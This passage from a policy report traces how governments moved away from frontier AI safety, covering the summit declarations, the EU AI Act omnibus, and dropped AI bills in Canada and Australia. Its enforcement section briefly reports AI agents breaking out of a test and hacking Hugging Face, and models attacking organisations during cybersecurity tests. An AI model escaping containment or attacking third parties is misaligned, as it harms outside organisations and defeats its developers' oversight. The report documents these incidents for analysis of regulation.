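Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence that it had demoted AI safety. The statement contained almost nothing about the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley Park, so a government that had stopped caring about those dangers could easily have signed it. Britain's complaints about national security and governance were fair. The signatories called for dialogue and cooperation and referred to work at the United Nations, but did not set out what any government should do about a dangerous model.

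Britain may have had reasons beyond the ones it stated. Labour had spent months trying to win American investment, and was reportedly delaying the frontier AI bill partly to suit Washington. A minister who wanted to avoid irritating Trump would have found the statement's vagueness a convenient objection. Britain also published no alternative wording to show what it wanted on security.

### Whether Paris was a missed opportunity

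Dario Amodei of Anthropic thanked the French for organising the Paris summit but called it a "missed opportunity". He thought governments had shown too little urgency, since he expected AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly as early as 2026 or 2027. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced AI, and its effects on the economy.

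Amodei's company, Anthropic, had an interest in some of what he wanted. Keeping democracies ahead meant, among other things, restricting China's supply of advanced chips, and several of Anthropic's competitors are based there. But he also wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, a requirement that would have applied to Anthropic too.

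The hosts replied that a wider agenda brought in more countries. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They worry about whether their people will have access to AI, how it will affect jobs and whether it will work in their languages. So they had little reason to attend a meeting about the unreleased models of a few American companies. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, had an obvious interest in this argument.

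The attendance figures support the hosts. The number of countries that signed the main text roughly doubled between Bletchley Park and Paris and rose again in New Delhi. As a matter of principle, the governments of countries without AI companies should also have a say, because their people would suffer along with everybody else if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

The hosts could have attracted more countries without dropping severe risk. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration with its warning of catastrophe, and most of them signed the still more explicit text in Seoul. Paris gained dozens of signatories but lost the United States and Britain. For an agreement on frontier models, that loss outweighed the gain, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States and Britain had the best-established testing institute.

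### New Delhi

In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host one of the summits. Narendra Modi's government called the event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars, and the themes of people, planet and progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes how the focus of the series had moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the real-world impact of AI.

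Governments promised very little in New Delhi. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they take note of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles, nearly all described as voluntary. The passage closest to safety, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", supports secure systems, voluntary measures by industry and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest", but does not mention any severe risk.

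At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of frontier risks was "especially urgent", but in New Delhi in 2026 they used milder language, writing that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained "important".

The modest wording helped attract a wide range of countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, and the ministry's list has since grown to 90. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. China is also on it, although TIME reported that it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

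The United States and Britain also signed. That week Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to TIME. The American government could still endorse the declaration because it contained so little governance.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text is less clear on global governance than the Paris statement, and it omits the challenge that AI poses to national security. If those gaps were enough to stop Britain signing in 2025, they should have been enough in 2026. Ministers may have decided that a weak text was harmless, or that relations with India mattered more. Still, the simplest explanation is that the United States joined Britain in refusing to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. This is an inference from which countries signed,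 and no minister has confirmed it.

The companies' promises changed in the same direction as the governments'. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to help researchers understand AI's effects on jobs and skills by sharing anonymised data on how people use it, and to ensure that tests of their models covered more languages.

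Both commitments are useful. Safeguards need to work in languages other than English, and data on jobs was close to one of the three things Amodei had asked for after Paris. But the companies made no new promise about when to withhold a dangerous model, and TIME noted that the commitments did not openly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. The companies could still be held to their older Seoul commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) led with a different result, a "$200 billion boost" in investment.

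### What happened to the risk thresholds

The most important promise governments made at any of the summits was to work out when a frontier model becomes too dangerous. In the Seoul ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe unless mitigated. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, nine months later.

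Such a threshold would turn a general worry into a rule for decisions. For example, governments might agree that a model has crossed it if tests show that the model substantially helps a person without scientific training make a nerve agent. The developer would then need strong safeguards before releasing the model. To write such a rule, governments would have to agree which abilities matter, how much help is too much and who runs the tests. Ministers in Seoul suggested also considering the model's tendencies, its existing safeguards and the setting in which people would use it.

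The British government presented this as a firmer commitment than it was, since the ministers had signed up only to a plan and an ambition. The government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the same release, Donelan said companies would set limits beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

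The companies largely did their part, but the governments did not. There was some preparatory work, including a public consultation in summer 2024 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains thresholds, proposals for them or a new deadline, though no government announced that it was abandoning the idea.

Changes of government explain part of this. By the time of the Paris summit, Sunak and Biden had left office, and South Korea's parliament had impeached Yoon for declaring martial law. France fits this explanation less well, because Macron's government had signed the statement in Seoul and then set the agenda in Paris.

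Promises made at the summits were easy to forget because there was no permanent staff and each host chose its own subjects and guests. A new host could simply start again. Velasco and colleagues had recommended a small permanent team, cooperation between the previous, current and next hosts, and meetings between summits to check progress on earlier commitments. Under those arrangements, someone in Paris would have had to report that the proposals were missing.

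The companies wrote most of the existing thresholds themselves and also assess their own models against them, although Sunak had said in 2023 that developers should not mark their own homework.

### The scientific report that continued

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has led ever since. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About a hundred experts contributed to the full reports, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel.

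The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the available safeguards work. It has continued to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Governments stopped mentioning these risks in their declarations, including the one signed in New Delhi, although officials there could read the report before signing.

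The report survived partly because it had the same chair throughout and a secretariat at Britain's Institute, so it did not depend on each new host taking an interest. It was also cheap and required little of governments, since it sets out evidence and does not recommend policies. Thresholds would have committed ministers to acting on such evidence. Ministers could keep paying for the report whatever they thought of regulation, and Kyle cited it when he explained the Institute's new name.

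### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss government is a permanent coalition of the country's main parties, from the Social Democrats to the nationalist right, so no single party will control the summit's agenda.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the priorities as using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Federal Council has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She is a former head of CERN, a physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly, and that experience is useful for getting governments to cooperate on testing.

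The description includes the word "safe" again, but it applies to the use of AI, and the risks that governments described in Seoul can arise while a company is still developing a model. The organisers say they have left the framework open enough to respond to events. They plan preparatory meetings before June, where a government that still wants thresholds could ask for them. Britain is meanwhile seeking a separate agreement, the Manchester Compact, through the G20.

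## The European Union's simplification of its AI rules

Unlike Britain, the EU already had an AI law when governments began to talk more about growth, and companies were preparing to comply with it when von der Leyen promised in Paris to cut red tape. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI by a year or more. It left the rules on the most capable models almost unchanged, and a few days later the Commission gained the power to enforce them. People who worry mainly about biased hiring software therefore have good reason to call this a demotion of safety, and much more reason than people who worry about frontier models.

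### What the AI Act requires

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes little on most AI products. Its text mainly covers high-risk uses.

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is used for one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, assessing people for credit or benefits, marking exams and weighing evidence for the police. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift. Annex I lists the laws that cover these products.

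Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to assess its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee and overrule the system. In the British government's hypothetical case of accountants using a biased recruitment tool, most of these duties would fall on the company that built the tool. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules.

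General-purpose models needed different rules, because nobody can predict everything people will use them for. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale, its developer must also reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

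These are roughly the frontier models that Labour had promised to regulate in Britain. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Annex III rules were due to take effect in August 2026 and the product rules in August 2027.

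### From Draghi's report to the omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had asked him to write. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that the EU needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year. He partly blamed regulation, counting around 100 EU technology laws. One of his examples was the AI Act's computing threshold, which some leading models had already exceeded.

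The Commission first dropped the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. People who sue over harm from AI often can't show what went wrong inside the system. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Many people suspected American pressure because the announcement came on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, but the Commission denied this.

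Axel Voss, the German MEP who was steering the directive through Parliament, objected strongly. His centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP), includes von der Leyen's party, so the dispute was not simply between left and right. A revised law on defective products, which covers software, fills part of the gap for products sold from 9 December 2026. It helps people injured by a product, but not someone who loses a job offer because of a biased algorithm.

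Two growth plans followed. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, much like Clifford's plan in Britain, covered computing centres, data, skills and adoption. It also promised to make the AI Act easier to follow. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encouraged companies and public bodies to consider AI first when solving problems.

Businesses wanted a delay as well as help with compliance. In July 2025 more than 40 executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Draghi said that the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks, though he thought the first stages of the Act had gone fairly smoothly. In November the Commission proposed a delay. It followed Draghi's advice on high-risk uses but did not change the threshold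 for frontier models that he had criticised in 2024.

### What the omnibus changed

In EU politics, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, was the AI part of a wider package on digital rules. Its first paragraph is about competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens. The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table compares the proposal and the final law with the original Act. The proposed dates also draw on two law firms' summaries, William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) and CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

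| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirms this; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
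| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to train staff | Companies take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems in high-risk fields that the developer judges not to be high-risk | Developer registers them in an EU database | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
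| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change to duties or dates | No change to duties or dates |

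Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, undid some of the Commission's cuts. They kept a weaker training duty for companies, kept the register, and shortened the delay before AI content must be marked. They also added the ban on "nudification" apps. A company breaks the ban by selling a system for making nudified images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

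But the final law is slower than the proposal on the main dates. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start soon after the standards were ready, and by a fixed date even if they never were. Lawmakers kept only the fixed date. Companies now know when the rules will start, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Under the original timetable, the cutoff for hiring tools would have been August 2026. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

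Other changes narrow what the rules cover. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. For example, the rules would cover software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger, but not software that only shortens the wait. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. How many are replaced will depend largely on how strictly it interprets "equivalent" protection.

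The change for machinery was the most disputed. Mondaq reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about Annex I. KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The Commission now has to write AI requirements into the machinery law that offer protection consistent with the AI Act. If it does this well and on time, people who work beside factory robots will lose little protection.

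A few changes help safety or have an uncertain effect on it. Companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, where this is strictly necessary. Smaller firms get simpler paperwork. The simplification law also delayed one of the Act's main measures for helping innovators, by giving governments another year, until August 2027, to set up their regulatory sandboxes.

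### Late standards and the charge of deregulation

The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards and many national regulators were not yet in place. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and the standards specify how to measure and document this. A company that follows an official standard can presume it is complying with the law. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and many governments were late to appoint regulators and the bodies that check products. Without the delay, companies would have had to interpret the law themselves, in some countries with no regulator to ask, and small firms would have found this hardest.

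More than 120 civil society groups had already attacked the whole planned digital package, which also covered data protection, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Some left-wing MEPs called the package deregulation. The Commission replied that it was adjusting how the AI Act would take effect without lowering protection.

The Commission was right that the standards were late, and starting the rules in August 2026 would have gone badly. But the original Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, and the Commission had not done so. The final law lists late specifications and late guidance among the reasons for delay, and both were largely the Commission's job. National governments had also contributed to the problem. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland asked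 other governments to consider a German idea for more time to set up national supervision, or a grace period before the Commission took late countries to court.

The real argument for some of the changes was the cost to business. Late standards have nothing to do with how much a company's staff should know about AI, or with whether a developer should register a system it has judged harmless. The duty to train staff had also applied since February 2025, so lawmakers weakened a rule that was already in force.

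The Commission estimated possible savings at €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 for each person in the EU. It did not produce an impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and offered no options that it "could meaningfully" compare. Yet starting on time with temporary guidance, or delaying only for small firms, were surely options. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements themselves stayed largely the same. But with the delay, those requirements would not yet protect an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027, although equality and data protection law would still apply.

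The law firm William Fry advised companies in December 2025 to keep preparing for the original deadline, because nobody knew whether the omnibus would pass in time. The omnibus later postponed the deadline by 16 months, so firms that followed this advice spent money earlier than they had to.

### How Parliament and the Council voted

The omnibus passed quickly by EU standards. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, dates the Council's position to 13 March 2026, Parliament's to 26 March and the deal between them to 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

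MEPs Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of the liberal group Renew led Parliament's work. Their committees backed a draft by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament then adopted its negotiating position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records.

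The final vote was less lopsided, at 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the breakdown by group.

| Group | Political position | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 114 | 4 | 11 |
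| Renew Europe | Liberal | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Conservative and nationalist right | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist right | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | Mixed | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The centre-right, liberals and centre-left voted together. They supplied 338 votes in favour, more than half of the 654 members who took part, and most Greens joined them. Opposition came mainly from the Left. The three groups furthest to the right mostly abstained and cast only 33 votes in favour, so the majority did not depend on them.

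The EPP and the three groups to its right had 342 members in the chamber, enough for a majority without the centre-left. In November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the EPP had used a majority of this kind to cut rules on companies' sustainability reporting. If the centre-left feared that the EPP might do the same on AI, it had a reason to settle for a moderate deal, though the vote count can't show whether that fear influenced anyone.

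The groups on the right had supported the text more in March. They held about 190 seats, and only 68 members of Parliament voted against or abstained, so many on the right must have voted for Parliament's position. It would have passed even if all of them had opposed it. By June most had stopped supporting the text. They may have thought the final deal too timid, or disliked giving more power to the Commission.

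France was the main exception to the agreement in the centre. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained. Of the 73 French MEPs who took part, only seven voted for the law, compared with 66 of the 90 Germans.

The vote is weaker evidence of agreement on deregulation than the total suggests. MEPs had to accept or reject the whole deal, which combined the delay with a popular ban on nudification apps. If they had rejected it in June, the high-risk rules would have applied to companies within seven weeks, before the standards were ready. A Green or Socialist could reasonably dislike the delay and still vote for the package. Many of the same parties had passed the AI Act two years earlier, and the deal kept most of it.

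The Council wanted certainty for business and limits on the Commission. Ireland called fixed dates essential. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a draft by Cyprus, then chair of the Council, that limited the AI Office's powers and gave the Commission less flexibility. The Commission had wanted to define those powers later in its own rules, but the final law sets them out in detail. Employment and social policy ministers formally adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Ministers from other policy areas often approve agreed texts, so this suggests that governments expected no further argument.

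### What stayed in place for frontier models

The omnibus did not remove or delay any of the duties on frontier models. This suggests that the EU had not turned against AI safety in general, because those duties would have been an obvious target. They fall on a handful of mostly American companies, and the Trump administration disliked them. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, as lawmakers had planned in 2024. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's sale, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales.

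Lawmakers did make one small cut in the omnibus, removing the Commission's power under the original Act to give an approved code of practice general validity across the EU, on the reasoning that codes have little legal force anyway. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Most of the big developers signed it, but Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the Commission has one less way to hold it to the code.

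The omnibus also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The office is now the only supervisor for most products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the law lets its officials inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order companies to give access. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

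Britain could only ask for Mythos 5.1, but the Commission can follow a request with an order. However, it has no right to enter buildings outside the EU, and the leading developers do most of their work in California. They could also decide not to sell a model in Europe.

The EU therefore shifted its priorities much as the Institute had, away from bias and other everyday harms but not from the most severe risks. This shift may be temporary, because the EU's rules on hiring tools are still due to start in December 2027 unless lawmakers delay them again.

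#### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office needs staff to use its powers. The Commission put their number at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Britain's Institute, which has no law to enforce, has nearly as many technical staff as the AI Office has staff in total.

The Commission estimated in its proposal that the AI Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff, leaving 38. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If these are the same posts, they cover the extra work the omnibus created (supervising products and running a sandbox) and add little capacity for checking frontier models. The final law entitles the office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the amount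 can still be negotiated each year.

### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission faced a serious case before its new powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then said that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

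The first formal step under the new powers came in August and was much broader. The Commission sent information requests about safety and transparency to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

In October the Commission sent specific requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company as of 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests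 for information" and was assessing the replies.

The hardest legal question is whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach for this reason. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion was written with planned trials in mind and fits poorly when an agent escapes from a closed test.

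The Commission, however, can reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover everything that happens before release. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models, and the word "development" would mean very little if the exemption were that broad. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The argument may still be hard to make if the companies had not yet released the models in the tests.

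The Commission knew that the Act's research exemption was unclear. When it proposed the omnibus in November 2025, it promised to prioritize guidance on the exemption, because companies had asked how it applied to areas such as medicines and medical devices. The omnibus then amended dozens of the Act's provisions but left the exemption unchanged.

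## Planned AI laws set aside in Canada and Australia

Unlike the EU, Canada and Australia had no AI law in force to delay. The Liberals, who have governed Canada since 2015, and Labor, which has governed Australia since 2022, each proposed binding rules on AI and then set them aside while still in office, so a change of governing party can't explain either case. Showing that left and right agreed on the retreat would require evidence from the opposition parties.

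### The Canadian bill

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AIDA was one part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy.

AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to look for risks of harm and bias, reduce them, check that their safeguards worked, keep records and publish a plain description of each system. Companies would also have had to tell the minister if a system caused serious problems or was likely to. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent risk. Fines for breaking the main duties would have gone up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was higher. Knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm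 could have led to prison.

The bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later, in regulations. In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and added separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems. With those amendments AIDA would have been similar to the EU's AI Act and would probably have covered frontier models. But its enforcer would have been weaker. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have worked inside the industry department, which also promoted the Canadian AI industry.

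MPs never voted on the amendments. A Commons committee was still working through the privacy part of the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, the prime minister, announced that he would resign and had the governor general prorogue Parliament. This ended the parliamentary session, and the bill died because it had not passed. As with Kyle's comprehensive bill in Britain, ministers had tied their AI rules to another disputed issue.

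The government decided to drop AIDA only after Mark Carney had succeeded Trudeau and won the April 2025 election. In June it introduced a cyber security bill that largely repeated one lost in the same prorogation as AIDA, but it did not bring back AIDA itself.

### What Solomon and the Conservatives said

Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech in the job, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He thought it would be hard for Canada to regulate alone while the United States and China showed no interest in constraints. His regulatory plans were mainly about privacy and data protection. That left developers of generative AI with a voluntary code, which the government had published in September 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA became law.

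The Conservatives, the main opposition party, had criticised AIDA for leaving its most important definitions to regulations and giving the minister too much discretion. They also said small companies could not tell whether the law would apply to them. Academics and civil liberties groups made some of the same complaints, so these were not simply arguments against regulating AI companies. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, thought Parliament was too slow on AI. In 2023 she helped found a cross-party caucus on emerging technology, and her 2024 bill would have made sexual deepfakes a crime.

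The Conservatives, however, did not offer an alternative law on high-impact or general-purpose systems. When Solomon moved away from AIDA, he abandoned a bill that his main opponents had never wanted. The two parties agreed that this bill should not pass, but that does not mean they agreed that Canada needed no law.

### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Companies would have to do the following:

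1. make somebody accountable for following the rules
2. manage risks
3. protect data and check its quality
4. test models and monitor them in use
5. keep people able to intervene
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI
7. let people challenge decisions
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records
10. have their compliance assessed.

Husic consulted on three ways to do this. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a separate AI Act. On the same day he published a voluntary standard with nearly the same list, so that companies could start early.

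That November, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. Senators from the Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, wrote separately that AI threatened cyber security, national security and jobs, but that rules should not hold back its benefits for productivity. This cautious position was compatible with either supporting or opposing the guardrails.

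Labor won a bigger majority in May 2025, and Husic lost his place in cabinet. The mandatory guardrails remained official policy for a while. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a July review by the medicines regulator, the TGA, still listed them as a possible way to fill gaps in health law.

In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the planned AI laws until ministers had finished checking where existing laws fell short. It said AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Husic, now a backbencher, called for an AI Act anyway.

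The commission had a fair point about ordinary uses of AI. If a bank's software discriminates against a borrower, discrimination law already applies, and a second set of duties may add more paperwork than protection. As in Britain, its argument is weaker when applied to developers of frontier models.

### The National AI Plan

The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, without the mandatory guardrails. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), makes existing laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. This approach is close to that of the British white paper of 2023. When describing the plan, Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, put economic opportunity first, then sharing the benefits, then safety, as quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan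 must move fast to protect Australians* (2025).

The Australian government also abandoned its proposal for an expert advisory body on AI. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) wrote that the country's safety policy amounted to little more than "a single dot point".

Anthony Albanese was Australia's prime minister both when the government proposed the guardrails and when it left them out. Husic's departure may have mattered more than any change in the opposition, but the commission's advice also gave his successor a defensible reason to drop the guardrails.

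### Two small safety institutes

In Seoul in May 2024, Canada and Australia endorsed the plan for a network of national AI safety institutes. Each then set up its own institute, following the British model.

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Promised April 2024; launched November 2024 | Announced November 2025; at work from 2026 |
| Initial budget | C$50 million over five years (about £28 million) | A$29.9 million (about £15 million) |
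| Home | Industry department, with research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity | Industry department |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Binding rules at the time | AIDA before Parliament | Guardrails left out of the national plan a week later |

These sums are small compared with the £240 million that Britain had promised its Institute by January 2026. Canada's money comes to C$10 million a year over five years, which could pay for a useful research programme but hardly for testing every new frontier model.

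The Canadian institute was designed to complement AIDA by supplying knowledge while a commissioner enforced the law. Trudeau's government promised it in the same package as C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office. The institute opened eight weeks before the prorogation that ended the bill, and it continued to operate afterward.

In Australia, the timing makes the institute look more like a substitute for the guardrails. Ayres announced it a week before the government published a plan that left them out. The institute would monitor and test AI capabilities and share its findings with ministers and regulators, who would rely on existing laws. New Kerala described its work similarly, including "timely responses" to risks. The work described required no new law, although testers would be useful to a government that later wanted one.

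### Mandatory rules return, for data centres

Albanese returned to binding rules in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He promised a single set of "clear, consistent and mandatory" standards, with legislation early in 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) called this a shift from the voluntary approach of the December plan.

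But these standards were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and minimise their water use. Companies would need artists' consent to train AI on their work. Albanese said trying to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk" could cost Australia investment altogether. He wanted frontier AI companies to come to Australia, and he proposed no rules in the speech for testing their models.

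Five days later the government listed its priorities for consumer safety. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, they include privacy reform, workplace safety, rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, and a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in protection from harm. Some of these priorities overlapped with the guardrails the government had set aside. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) presented the list as building on the "recent establishment" of the safety institute.

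Albanese also created an Office of AI in his own department. PM&C's *Office of AI* lists designing the standards and enabling AI training in Australia among the office's responsibilities, so the same officials were expected to write the rules and attract the companies.

The Coalition, the opposition on the right, said in FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) that running AI policy from the prime minister's department would just create more bureaucracy. The government also faced criticism from within Labor, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026), whose headline attributed the phrase "doomed to failure" to someone in the party.

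### The Medicare breach

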